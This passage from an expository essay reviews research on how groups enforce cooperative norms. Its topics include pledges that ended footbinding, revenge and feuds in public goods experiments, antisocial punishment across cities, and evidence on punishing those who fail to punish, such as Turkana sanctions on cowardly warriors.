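The sociologist Damon Centola and three colleagues showed such a tipping point in a simpler setting, in an experiment published in 2018. Groups of 20 to 30 people settled on a name for a face in a picture, and members earned money when they gave the same name as their partner. The researchers then planted participants who insisted on a different name. Once the planted participants made up about a quarter of a group, the rest switched. Nobody punished anyone for using the wrong name, so the share required to overturn an enforced rule could well be larger, as it is in the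 camp.

A public pledge lets people change together without each having to trust that others will follow. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie 1996) explains the best-known case, the end of footbinding in China, as an escape from a custom that families could not easily abandon alone. Families bound their daughters' feet, causing years of pain and sometimes death, because a girl with natural feet could not make a proper marriage, so even parents who opposed the custom followed it. A 1665 attempt to abolish it failed completely despite severe penalties, as did an edict in 1847.

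In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise ensured that daughters with unbound feet could still find husbands. A pledge of this kind needs only enough families to marry among themselves, even if they are a minority of the country. Later societies also publicised the harm binding did and the disapproval of other countries, and one of them eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share of women with bound feet was 99 per cent in 1889, 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919.

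The speed of the change fits Mackie's account better than it fits gradual modernisation, but it doesn't show how much of the change the pledges caused. There was also a revolution in those years, and a new ban in 1912 succeeded in many places. Footbinding also differs from recursive punishment because families who refused it lost marriage prospects even if nobody punished the people who tolerated their refusal.

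Mackie suggested that pledges might also end female genital cutting in parts of Africa. In 1998 he learned that villagers in Malicounda, in Senegal, had come up with the same method without knowing of his article, and that nearby villages were making pledges too. But a 2015 study of 45 communities in Sudan, by Charles Efferson and colleagues, found that the share of families who cut their daughters varied widely between communities. If marriage alone sustained the custom, either nearly all families or almost none should have cut their daughters in most communities. A pledge probably helps more where families all want to stop and are waiting for each other than where they disagree about the practice itself.

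People can also abandon a rule one by one if others can no longer see who follows it. In Chile, political parties printed their own ballot papers until 1958, which allowed landlords to check how their tenants voted. The economists Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson found that right-wing parties had done better in districts with more of these tenants, and that the difference disappeared once the state introduced a secret ballot. Landlords enforced that rule rather than fellow tenants, but neighbours enforcing a rule have the same need to see who follows it.

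How a group lives can also affect how it enforces useful rules. Singh and colleagues compare two Israeli farming settlements of similar size. In one, members worked and ate together, and public opinion was enough to keep order. In the other, families mostly worked and ate in their own households, and members had to set up a judicial committee to keep order.

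## Mistakes, revenge and the punishment of cooperators

Boyd and Richerson's moralists cope well with ordinary mistakes. When someone fails to work, the others punish them and the conflict ends. This assumes that everyone agrees about what happened, offenders don't retaliate, and people punish only rule-breakers. Groups often don't meet these conditions, and punishment can then destroy more than cooperation produces.

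### When people disagree about what happened

Members can use standing to decide whom to punish only if they all keep the same record of it. Suppose Ada, Ben, Cal and Dee are building a fence under the moralists' rule, and punishing an innocent member is also an offence, as in Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's ostracism game. Ada cuts what she thinks is her share of the posts and goes home. Ben has counted them and knows she is short, but Cal and Dee were working elsewhere and assume she finished.

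| Round | Second stage | What Ben believes | What the others believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ben punishes Ada | Cal and Dee let Ada off | Ben attacked Ada |
| 2 | Ben punishes Cal and Dee; all three others punish Ben | All three attacked him | Ben attacked Cal and Dee |
| 3 | Ben punishes all three; all three punish Ben | All three attacked him again | Ben attacked all three |

Round 3 then repeats for as long as the group lasts. All four people work every day, and each believes they are following the rule. With p = 1 and k = 0.5, Ben loses 4.5 a round and each of the others loses 1.5. If everyone had counted the posts, Ada would have lost 3 and each punisher 0.5, just once. Dropping the ban on attacking innocent members would stop the others from retaliating, but Ben would still punish them, because he believes each of them keeps failing to punish the other two.

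If Ben had cared only about his payoff, he would have spared Ada. Punishing her lowers his payoff by 0.5 at once and by another 3 if the group meets again, whereas sparing her is safe because nobody else knows there was anything to punish. Disputes can arise even when nearly everyone sees the offence, because one person who misses it is enough to start one. In a band of 30 where each person has a 2 per cent chance of missing an offence, at least one of the 29 potential punishers misses it 44 per cent of the time.

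Ohtsuki and colleagues' reputation model leaves out such disputes, because everyone in it shares the same judgements, including wrong ones. Kim and Murase's model covers missing records, which are easier to handle than conflicting ones.

Even without punishment, people can struggle to coordinate when they see only some of the others' choices. In *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, Deck and Nikiforakis (2012) let people watch each other's choices in real time. Almost all groups settled on the best outcome when everyone could see everyone. Watching didn't help when people were arranged in a ring and saw only their immediate neighbours, apparently because they were unsure how to interpret their neighbours' choices.

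People can also judge the same act by different rules. If some members of a group gain more from a project than others, some might think that everyone should contribute equally, and others that those who gain more should contribute more. Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012), in *Normative conflict and feuds*, created this situation in a public goods experiment. Punishment was much more likely to provoke retaliation and start a feud than in groups whose members all gained equally. The possibility of a feud sustained cooperation, but the losses from feuding cancelled the whole benefit.

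### When offenders hit back

An offender may take revenge even when nobody disputes the facts. Under the rule with the added ban, retaliating against a punisher is a new offence, and everyone else responds to it. The experiment in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis 2004; journal version 2008) shows what can happen when nobody else may step in.

Students in groups of four played ten rounds. In each round they received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a project that returned 0.4 tokens to every member for each token contributed. After seeing each other's contributions, they could buy punishment points, each of which cut the target's income for the round by 10 per cent. One point cost 1 token, five cost 7 and ten cost 30. Those who had received points then learned how many each person had given them, and could buy points against those people at the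 same prices. Players' identifying numbers changed every round, so nobody could single out a player for revenge in a later round.

Sixty students played both with these options and without any punishment. Another 24 took part in sessions that allowed punishment but no revenge.

| Average contribution out of 20 | No punishment | Punishment and revenge | Punishment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 3.5 | 8.4 | 14.8 |
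| New group every round | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10.4 |

The 5.0 is the average of the three sessions. Nikiforakis gives an overall figure of 3.77, which doesn't match the session results. Whichever figure is right, contributions fell over time, and by the last round more than half the players in the fixed groups gave nothing.

Players retaliated after 30 per cent of the 91 punishments in the fixed groups and 25 per cent of the 136 in the changing ones. The threat of revenge seems to have done more damage than revenge itself. There was plenty of free riding to punish, yet people punished less often than in an earlier experiment by Fehr and Gächter that ruled revenge out. Punishment was also less effective, with about 30 per cent of those punished then giving more, compared with 78 to 89 per cent in the earlier experiment. One player in a fixed group bought 77 punishment points without getting the others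 to cooperate more.

As Nikiforakis notes, the design best fits situations where people can't punish those who fail to punish, and contributions might have been higher if they could. Cooperation may also benefit when players can recognise each other. Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, gave 192 students in Valencia fixed numbers so they could follow each other's conduct over 30 rounds. Cooperation was no lower than in earlier experiments that ruled out revenge. It was higher when players could tell others how much to contribute, or had to send a message when they retaliated. But fixed numbers also make long feuds possible. In *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*, Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011) found that people mostly avoided such feuds by punishing much less, and that cooperation and earnings then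 declined.

Whether people take revenge depends partly on who punishes them. Munoz and Nikiforakis (2023), in *Experimental evidence shows that ulterior motive attribution drives counter-punishment*, compared identical punishments by a victim and by an unaffected third person. The victim's punishment was 66 per cent more likely to provoke retaliation. This is a problem for groups that build fences, because everyone who punishes an idler is also a victim of the idling. Bystanders may not side with the punisher. In an experiment by Nicklisch and Wolff (2010), they judged contributions by a standard of full cooperation, but also favoured retaliation against harsh punishment. Such a group could disagree about whether an act of revenge was itself an offence.

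Fear of revenge may also protect the worst offenders. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016, *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations in the field*) ran a field experiment with strangers. They found that people did not punish serious violations more than minor ones, and worried more about retaliation when the violation was serious.

### Why revenge can pay

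In the experiments, revenge usually brings the avenger no money. Wolff (2012), in *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation*, shows that it can pay in repeated games if it makes punishers give up. The model has groups of three and four types of player:

- **Punishers** contribute and punish defectors, but stop punishing for good once someone retaliates.
- **Conditional cooperators** contribute as long as at least one other member did so in the previous round, and never punish.
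- **Reluctant cooperators** free ride until someone punishes them, and then behave like conditional cooperators.
- **Retaliators** never contribute and always hit back.

When a retaliator joins two punishers, both punish it in the first round and it punishes both in return, losing 2(p + k). After that, the punishers leave the retaliator alone and keep contributing, because each sees the other doing so. If the retaliator cooperated instead, it would lose c in every round, or c/(1 − w) over the life of the group. With c = 1, k = 0.5 and p = 1.5, it loses 4 by retaliating. By cooperating, it would lose 2.5 if w is 0.6, but 5 if w is 0.8. Retaliators can therefore invade whenever w is above 0.75. The prospect of many more rounds, which helped to keep moralists compliant, here makes it worthwhile to retaliate once.

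When interactions are expected to end sooner, punishers can resist retaliators but can't maintain full cooperation if mutation keeps producing new defectors. Conditional cooperators spread because they avoid the losses from punishing these defectors. Once punishers have become scarce, retaliators take over. Reluctant cooperators then replace the retaliators, because they avoid fights with the occasional punisher and gain from the cooperation that follows. Punishers can now make these reluctant cooperators cooperate, and the cycle begins again. Periods of defection usually last longer than periods of cooperation. With w at 0.8 and a mutation rate of 1 per cent, the population instead settles into a mixture in which about 60 per cent cooperate in the first round and 53 per cent later. Without mutation, punishers die out and these rates fall to 50 and 37.5 per cent.

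None of Wolff's players punishes leniency, so the model doesn't directly test a recursive rule. If such a rule required people to keep punishing a retaliator, the punisher would lose k + p each time instead of k. In a group of three, sparing the retaliator saves 2, but the one remaining member can punish leniency with an expected loss of only 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so the rule fails. In the band of 30 with k = 0.5 and p = 1, sparing a retaliator saves 1.5 and brings an expected loss of about 25. So recursive punishment can overcome revenge in a larger group, provided the others see the revenge and agree that it was wrong.

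### When people punish cooperators

Some people punish others who contributed at least as much as they did. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) found this in all 16 cities where they ran the same public goods experiment, with 1,120 students in total. Groups of four played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, again with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4. One token spent on punishment took three from the target. Players did not learn who had punished them.

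| City | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In Boston and Melbourne, players almost never punished cooperators, but players in some other cities punished high contributors as severely as low ones. Players contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). The option to punish clearly or probably raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

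Revenge explains part of this antisocial punishment. Players who were punished in one round punished cooperators more in the next, presumably because they guessed that cooperators had punished them. This effect was clear in seven cities and weak or uncertain in the others. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people more readily excused tax evasion and fare dodging. But a comparison of 16 groups of students can't show which of these conditions causes it, and a single city can't represent a whole country.

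Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some players dislike anyone who gives less or more than most people do. If so, the players who punish high contributors are enforcing a rule that demands modest contributions, and the punishment isn't a breakdown of enforcement. Boyd and Richerson's result allows for such a rule, as it does for almost any other.

Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games*, showed that the effect of punishment on cooperation depends on who can punish whom. Punishment helped cooperation in earlier models, where people could contribute, defect or stay out for a modest fixed payoff, but only contributors could punish, and they could punish only defectors or those who stayed out. Rand and Nowak let each type punish any of the three, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 strategies. Punishment no longer increased cooperation,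 and selection favoured substantial antisocial punishment. Most of the antisocial punishers are people who stay out, as *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) explains. By punishing contributors, they prevent cooperators from doing better and replacing them.

It is debatable whether people who have left a project could punish those still in it. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, found that selection favours cooperation again if defectors can punish cooperators but those who stay out can't. Coordination is also only a partial remedy. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, allowed every strategy in their model and found that people can come to punish defectors together, but that antisocial punishers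 can coordinate too.

Enforcers can also be punished. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (August 2026) models an institution that fines various groups in a population where some cooperators punish or reward others. Fining these enforcers lowers cooperation because they both cooperate and limit defection. The best policies fine defectors alone, but at the settings tested even these only slow the decline of cooperation.

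### Free riders among the antisocial punishers

Defectors who punish cooperators also face a second-order free-rider problem. In *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, Szolnoki and Perc (2017) placed four types of player on a grid: non-punishing cooperators, non-punishing defectors, cooperators who punish defectors, and defectors who punish cooperators. Players interacted in overlapping groups of five and tended to copy neighbours who did better.

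If contributions are multiplied by 3.8 before the group shares them, clusters of cooperators survive without punishment, and antisocial punishers have little effect. At a multiplier of 3, cooperators need punishment to survive. When the grid contains only punishing cooperators and antisocial punishers, the antisocial punishers always win. Adding defectors who don't punish can reverse this result. Near a cluster of punishing cooperators, these defectors do better than the antisocial punishers because they avoid the losses from punishing. They spread into the antisocial punishers' territory and form a thin layer around the cluster, while the punishing cooperators advance into the layer from inside. Once the antisocial punishers have gone, the punishing cooperators eliminate the remaining defectors.

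This works only if punishing reduces the punisher's own payoff by a fair amount. When the reduction is small, the defectors in the layer have little advantage, and either the three types replace each other in a cycle or the antisocial punishers win. The defectors who shield enforcers from indiscriminate helpers in Sasaki and Uchida's model also keep out antisocial types.

The rescue would not help a band of 30. It disappears if everyone interacts with everyone, and in one run on a grid of 640,000 players, the punishing cooperators barely survived long enough for the layer to form. It also depends on the antisocial punishers not punishing those who fail to punish. If they followed a recursive rule, under which people must not contribute and must punish anyone who contributes or fails to punish a contributor, the defectors in the layer would also be breaking the rule.

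### When punishment destroys more than it protects

Even well-aimed punishment lowers the payoffs of both people involved. A contribution adds b − c to the group's total, and a punishment removes k + p. Punishment therefore leaves the group better off only if

extra contributions × (b − c) > number of punishments × (k + p).

In the experiment across 16 cities, each contributed token produced a net gain of 0.6 tokens, while each token spent on punishment destroyed 4 in total. One punishment point therefore had to raise contributions by nearly seven tokens for the group to break even. In Boston, contributions rose by 8.7 tokens per person, a net gain of 5.2 tokens each, so the group benefited as long as each member received fewer than 1.3 points per round on average. In Athens, contributions did not rise, so every punishment point left the group worse off.

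Moralists can waste resources even without revenge or malice. In the band of 30 with c = 5, k = 0.5, p = 1 and e = 0.02, punishing accidental slips leaves the average member about 0.9 a round worse off, so b must be above 5.9 for the rule to make people better off than if nobody worked. If only the six punishers needed to deter refusal responded to each slip, the average loss would fall to about 0.2. But under the rule everyone must join in, and holding back to avoid waste is an offence. *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (2025) reports that adjusting enforcement to circumstances can reduce such losses among simulated players who interact with their neighbours.

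Milder punishment does not necessarily reduce a group's losses. Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, varied how much each punishment reduced its target's earnings. The larger the reduction, the more people contributed, and at high levels nearly everyone cooperated and groups were better off. Below a certain level, punishment could not stop cooperation from declining, so groups bore the losses from punishment and gained little.

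Time can help groups with punishment because people punish less once they cooperate. *In the long run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2015) extended the game to 30 rounds. When nobody could take revenge, groups with punishment earned more than groups without it. When people could retaliate, and could choose freely whom to punish and when, the researchers found no systematic rise in earnings over groups without punishment.

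## Whether people punish those who do not punish

In the models, members enforce a recursive rule because they expect to suffer if they don't. It is hard to establish whether real people behave this way. Suppose Ben doesn't punish an idler, and Ada then takes some of Ben's money. She may be punishing him for that, but she may also resent how little he contributed, want revenge for something he did earlier, or dislike that he kept his money while others spent theirs on punishing.

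A convincing study would compare Ben with someone who behaved identically but punished the idler. Ada would also have to give something up, because moralists lose k each time they punish, whereas people lose nothing by expressing disapproval on a questionnaire. The penalty would also have to be frequent and large enough to make lenient people punish more. This last requirement is less demanding than it sounds, because a member gains much less from leniency than from refusing the target behaviour.

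### Groups that can punish twice

The simplest test gives players of the public goods game a second chance to punish. *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2004) reports such a test with 128 students at Brown University, who played in groups of four for 18 periods. In each period they received 10 experimental dollars, chose how much to contribute, and could then pay 0.25 to take 1 from another member. After every third period, they saw how much each person had taken from low, average and high contributors, and could punish again at the same price. Half the students judged only their own group, and the other half judged all 16 people in the session.

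The regressions in the paper imply the following losses from this second-order punishment, in experimental dollars.

| Conduct over the previous three periods | Own group judges | Whole session judges |
|---|---|---|
| Punished nobody | 0.32 | about 0 |
| Took 1 from low contributors | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Took 1 from high contributors | 1.18 | 0.47 |

The first two rows show that students who had punished free riders lost more than those who had punished nobody. Moralists would have done the reverse. The students who had punished free riders did so less afterwards. But those who had punished high contributors lost the most, and they also held back afterwards. *Can second-order punishment deter perverse punishment?* (2006) concludes that the two effects roughly cancelled out, and that contributions and efficiency rose slightly but not significantly.

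The students had little information for identifying second-order free riders. Identifying letters changed every period, so nobody could tell how much a non-punisher had contributed. When everyone in the session judged, a student with no punishments on record might have been in a group without free riders.

Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, gave participants better information and separated punishment for leniency from revenge for being punished. In Rennes, 120 students played in fixed groups of four for 20 periods, and each received 20 tokens per period. The treatments differed in what group members learned before they could punish again.

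| Treatment | What members learned about the earlier punishment | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One round of punishment | – | 15.5 |
| Two rounds, no revenge | Who had punished the others | 16.2 |
| Two rounds, revenge only | Who had punished them | 7.2 |
| Two rounds, full information | Everything | 10.6 |
| Five rounds, full information | Everything, after each round | 9.9 |

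In this experiment, people punished leniency. Where members could see how the others had been punishing, those who had punished less than average received more points in the second round, even after the researchers allowed for how much they had contributed. For each point they received, lenient members assigned about 0.15 more points in the next period under full information, and 0.08 more when revenge was impossible. This response was weak. Even under full information, a lenient member had to receive six or seven points to assign one more, and each point received took away 10 per cent of the member's income from the contribution stage.

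Letting members see how the others had punished raised contributions by 0.7 tokens when revenge was impossible and by 3.4 when it was possible. Neither increase is statistically significant, with only six groups in each treatment. Letting members see who had punished them lowered contributions by 8.3 tokens when they could not see how the others had punished and by 5.6 when they could, and both decreases are significant.

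Further rounds made things worse. With five rounds of punishment, members earned less on average than the 20 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. In one group, a member who had contributed 12 tokens assigned five punishment points to a member who had contributed nothing. The free rider retaliated with one point, and the two kept punishing each other in turn until the rounds ran out. This exchange alone reduced the contributor's income for the period from 20.8 tokens to −0.4, and the free rider's from 32.8 to −3.

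Traulsen and colleagues found that second-order punishment made no significant difference to cooperation when participants punished each other directly. When they punished through a fund, it raised cooperation but reduced efficiency.

### Victims and bystanders

In *Cooperation in social dilemmas*, Kiyonari and Barclay (2008) ran three experiments in which people could reward each other as well as punish. Participants did not punish those who had failed to punish free riders, and they did not reward those who had punished free riders. Nor did they approve of punishers more than non-punishers, even when the non-punishers were clearly unwilling to use sanctions to support cooperation. They did support people who rewarded cooperators, either by rewarding them in turn or by imposing second-order punishment on those who gave no rewards.

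People may punish leniency less when the lenient person was a victim of the offence. In *When do we punish people who don't?*, Martin, Jordan and colleagues (2019) used games with real money and descriptions of everyday situations. Participants consistently punished observers who let an offender off, but punished lenient victims less, and sometimes not at all. In a thesis, Gardner (2025) found a similar pattern in judgements of people who forgave a cheat in an economic game. Participants accepted forgiveness from the victim, but they judged an observer who forgave to be extremely immoral and sanctioned them.

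One explanation is that people think victims have a right to forgive a wrong done to them, but that an observer who does nothing abandons somebody else. This could account for the weak results in public goods games. Free riding in these games harms every other member, so each person who might punish it is also a victim. The same is true of the band building a fence. A member who lets an idler off gives up something of their own, though the leniency also hurts the rest.

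The largest of these experiments with reported numbers uses third parties who have nothing at stake. Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025), in *Collective Sanction Enforcement*, recruited 254 students in Newcastle, United Kingdom, and 262 in Sonipat, India. Two players each received 40 points and decided once whether to send 16 to the other. The experimenters tripled any points sent. Third parties with 60 points each could then pay one point to remove three from either player. Some pairs faced one third party and others faced three. In a further treatment, the three third parties could also punish one another at the same price.

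In Newcastle, third parties who could punish one another often punished leniency. When one third party had punished the exploiter of a cooperator less severely than another had, the stricter one paid to punish the more lenient one in 55 per cent of 238 cases. Third parties who punished cooperators were also punished, in a little under half the cases.

The threat of being punished apparently made the third parties stricter. In Newcastle, third parties each punished exploiters less when two others were present than when alone, but this reduction largely disappeared when the three could punish one another. Their combined punishment was then large enough to make exploitation unprofitable. The figures below are the players' average payoffs in Newcastle, minus what third parties took.

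| Treatment | Cooperating with a cooperator | Exploiting a cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 72 | 88 |
| One third party | 70.4 | 76.3 |
| Three third parties | 68.0 | 66.0 |
| Three who can punish one another | 64.4 | 58.0 |

With three third parties, the difference in payoff between cooperating and exploiting is significant only when the third parties can also punish one another. Even then, a player who expected the other to defect did better by defecting. The two players did not cooperate significantly more. In Newcastle, 67 per cent cooperated with one third party, 81 per cent with three, and 63 per cent with three who could punish one another, and none of these differences is significant. Each pair played only once, so the players had no chance to learn that exploiting no longer paid.

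In Sonipat, third parties punished less overall. They did punish others for sparing defectors, but the possibility of being punished for this had no detectable effect on how they treated the players, and defecting remained more profitable.

### Why these results are hard to interpret

People who don't punish leniency in a short anonymous game might still do so elsewhere. Boyd and Richerson's moralists punish a non-punisher because the others will punish them in the next round if they don't. An experiment with a single stage of second-order punishment removes this reason, because nobody can respond to what people do in that stage. In most of these games, players also can't recognise each other later. Selfish players would never punish leniency under such conditions, even if they would do so reliably in a real band. These experiments can therefore test whether people have a taste for punishing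 leniency, but not whether fear of the next round would make them do it.

The game with five rounds comes closer, since members could punish whatever had happened in the first four. But they used more points in the last round than in any of the middle ones, and Denant-Boemont and colleagues suspect that some were waiting until nobody could retaliate. If so, those members feared retaliation more than being punished for not punishing.

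The players also had no agreed rule about who should punish. If three others have already punished an idler, a fourth who doesn't may look sensible rather than lazy. People in ordinary groups can settle this by talking, but participants in these experiments saw only numbers on a screen.

Positive results have a different weakness: participants can respond only in the ways the experimenter offers. In the final stage in Newcastle, third parties looked at 30 situations and decided in each how many points to take from the other two. Only one or two of the situations were real. A participant who chose the maximum penalty of ten points for one person every time would have expressed disapproval 30 times but paid only 20 points in total. Participants also could not respond in other ways, such as complaining or rewarding the stricter colleague.

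When the only possible action is to punish, some people will punish for no good reason. In the same treatment, third parties punished 24 per cent of the cooperators whom the other player had exploited, although these cooperators had broken no rule. Some of the 55 per cent who punished leniency may likewise have been confused or spiteful, or may have punished only because no other action was available. But third parties punished a colleague who had been more lenient towards a defector much more often than one who had been stricter, which suggests that leniency was part of the reason. A test that also offered rewards and messages would better show how much people care about leniency.

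### Cowardice among the Turkana

The best field evidence comes from the Turkana, about a million herders in northern Kenya who have traditionally had no central authority to enforce their rules. Their warriors raid neighbouring peoples for cattle. A raiding party can include several hundred men, many of whom are neither relatives nor regular companions, and each man has roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying. Anyone who hangs back or goes home early avoids much of the danger, so a raid poses the same problem as the fence, with much more at stake.

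In 2011 the anthropologists Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd published a study of 88 recent raids. They found that some men deserted or acted cowardly, and that the community punished them, with penalties that included collective beatings and fines. Men of similar age who herd, raid and attend gatherings together carry out the more serious punishments. The study is direct evidence of first-order punishment in a large group without a state.

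The 2011 study left open why anyone takes part in these punishments. Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, investigated this by telling Turkana adults stories about an imaginary warrior who sees another man act as a coward on a raid. In one version the warrior punishes the coward, and in another he does not. Seventy people answered seven questions about the warrior, including whether he had done wrong, whether they would criticise or punish him, and whether they would refuse to help him or to let him marry into their family.

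Participants disapproved of the lenient warrior much more than of the one who punished. The two stories differed only in whether he punished, so the difference in disapproval must have been due to his leniency. In another set of stories, 59 people reacted the same way to a man who imposed no sanctions over his wife's adultery. The statistical tests appear to treat each person's seven answers as separate observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are, but the differences are very large.

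People disapproved even more strongly of a warrior who punished too harshly or punished an innocent man. They also objected when the punisher had not consulted others or did not belong to the group responsible for punishing. They disapproved more of revenge for a deserved punishment than of revenge for an undeserved one.

These rules help prevent disputes between moralists over who has offended. A Turkana man has to join in punishing someone once his age-mates have agreed that the person deserves it. Everyone learns from their discussion who is in bad standing and what each man is supposed to do, so a man who stays away can't easily claim that he saw nothing wrong.

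The stories cannot show that anyone would give something up to punish leniency, because people gave up nothing by answering questions about an imaginary man. Mathew also found no reported case in which the Turkana had directly sanctioned a real second-order free rider. She suggests that clear cases may be rare or hard to detect, or that mild consequences may be enough, because helping to punish a coward is a much smaller sacrifice than fighting. Both explanations fit the models, where occasions for second-order punishment become very rare when people make few mistakes. But there would also be no reported cases if the Turkana disapproved of leniency and did nothing about it.

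Mathew argues that the same moral reaction supports both punishing cowards and punishing those who don't punish them, since leniency angers people in much the same way as cowardice does. This is close to Axelrod's assumption that the two kinds of vengefulness are linked, although it doesn't show that they go together in the same individuals.

She also suggests that where police and courts do most of the punishing, people have less need for informal rules about how to punish, and those rules may decay. This might explain why students behave so differently, attacking cooperators and punishers in experiments, though nobody has tested it directly.

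### Punishing on behalf of others

A recursive rule requires people to act against offenders who have done them no direct harm. In 2008 the anthropologist Frank Marlowe and his colleagues compared how willing people are to do this in about a dozen societies, from foragers to city dwellers. In their game, one player split a sum of money with a second, who had no say. A third player, who had half that sum, could give up a fifth of it to take three times that amount from the first player.

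People in larger, more complex societies punished unfair divisions significantly more often. The Hadza, foragers who live in small camps in Tanzania, would punish someone who treated them badly but seldom punished someone for mistreating a third person. This is some evidence against the idea that recursive punishment began in small foraging bands, since the Hadza live in groups much like the band of 30.

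It doesn't rule the idea out. The game was anonymous, and people who know each other well may not see the point of paying to punish someone they can't identify. People in a small camp can also argue with an offender, tell others or move away. Nor can a comparison of a dozen societies separate the effect of group size from the effects of markets, schooling or religion, which tend to change with it. The Turkana fit the pattern in that they punish on behalf of a very large population, but they lack the central institutions that large societies usually have.

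The contrast between Newcastle and Sonipat suggests that culture may also influence whether people punish leniency. Kamei and colleagues chose the two places because family ties have historically been looser in Britain than in India, and earlier research had linked loose ties to a greater willingness to punish on behalf of strangers. Their results are consistent with that research, but one university can't represent a whole country. Otto (2026) notes that behaviour in cooperation experiments varies greatly between countries, and that cultural background explains most of the variation. An experiment in one city is therefore a poor guide to whether people in general punish leniency.

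### Guala's criticism

In 2012 the philosopher Francesco Guala argued that researchers had read too much into punishment experiments. He accepted that people will pay to punish free riders in a laboratory, but denied that this explains cooperation elsewhere, because he found hardly any evidence of individuals there punishing free riders on their own initiative at a significant loss to themselves.

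Guala drew on anthropologists' descriptions of small societies and on studies of people who share pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems. Members of these groups mostly punish offenders by gossiping about them, mocking them or avoiding them, which puts the punisher at little risk. When they do use violence, they usually agree on it first, so that no one faces the offender's revenge alone. Groups that manage a shared resource often appoint monitors and set small fines. An experiment that lets people punish only by paying to destroy someone's money, without talking to anyone, leaves out most of these methods.

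In one of the more than twenty commentaries published with the article, the economist Simon Gächter replied that punishment is rare wherever it works, because people cooperate when they expect punishment, which leaves little to punish. An observer who sees few punishments in a village therefore can't conclude that the threat is unimportant.

That reply is correct, but it makes the claim hard to test. A village where everyone cooperates for fear of punishment may look the same as one where they cooperate for other reasons, until someone breaks a rule. Observers therefore have to study what happens after violations, as Mathew and Boyd did.

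Drawing partly on the Turkana, the economist Samuel Bowles, together with Boyd, Mathew and Richerson, replied that punishment can be both coordinated and burdensome to those who carry it out. Men who agree to beat a coward still have to take part, and each might prefer to leave it to the others.

People also sometimes punish alone. Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis had actors break everyday rules in an Athens metro station by dropping litter or blocking the side of an escalator where people walk. A small minority of passengers confronted them, though they had nothing to gain. These few rebukes to strangers are evidence that uncoordinated punishment exists, but not that it keeps groups cooperating.

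Guala's criticism is persuasive about people who punish alone and lose a lot by doing so. It is a weaker objection to Boyd and Richerson's theory, which is compatible with people talking before they punish and in which a moralist's punishment can be mild if everyone joins in. But the criticism applies more strongly to second-order punishment than to first-order punishment. Anthropologists have recorded many beatings, fines and executions of offenders, but few cases of groups punishing someone for staying out of a punishment. Mathew asked about this among the Turkana and found no cases.

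### Fines, gossip, shunning or lost rewards

Most evidence that people fine second-order free riders comes from experiments that gave participants the option. Some participants use it, especially against third parties who have nothing at stake, but in groups whose members can see who punished them, revenge does more harm than these fines do good. Outside the laboratory, the clearest penalties fall on people whose job is to enforce a rule. Martin and colleagues give the example of a boss who loses their position for failing to discipline employees. An organisation imposes that penalty on someone with a recognised duty, so it is weak evidence on whether neighbours would fine each other for staying out of a dispute.

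The evidence that people withhold rewards from non-punishers is weaker than it might seem. Kiyonari and Barclay's participants withheld support from people who failed to reward cooperators, but they treated punishers no better than non-punishers. Paying punishers may even reduce cooperation. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, which included a 12-round experiment with 668 people, found that cooperation suffered when third parties earned a bonus for punishing. One proposed explanation is that people normally take punishment as a sign that they have done wrong, but find that less believable when the punisher earns a bonus.

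Shunning a lenient person requires others to notice whom that person has been dealing with. Experiments in which people decide whom to help give mixed evidence on whether they notice this. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* describes a test by Manfred Milinski and others in which people saw that someone had refused to help. They treated the refuser the same way whether or not they could also see the past behaviour of the person who had been denied help. If people ignore this information, those who shun an offender look selfish and those who keep helping one look generous. The Turkana answers are more encouraging, since refusing help and refusing marriage were among the reactions Mathew asked about, but they concern what people say they would do.

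The evidence is strongest for disapproval, including the gossip that spreads it. Turkana adults condemned the lenient warrior, and Gardner's participants condemned the forgiving observer. Disapproval also avoids Guala's objection, because speaking badly of someone who isn't present carries little risk. But most of the evidence comes from stated opinions about imaginary people, and Kiyonari and Barclay found no such disapproval in their games.

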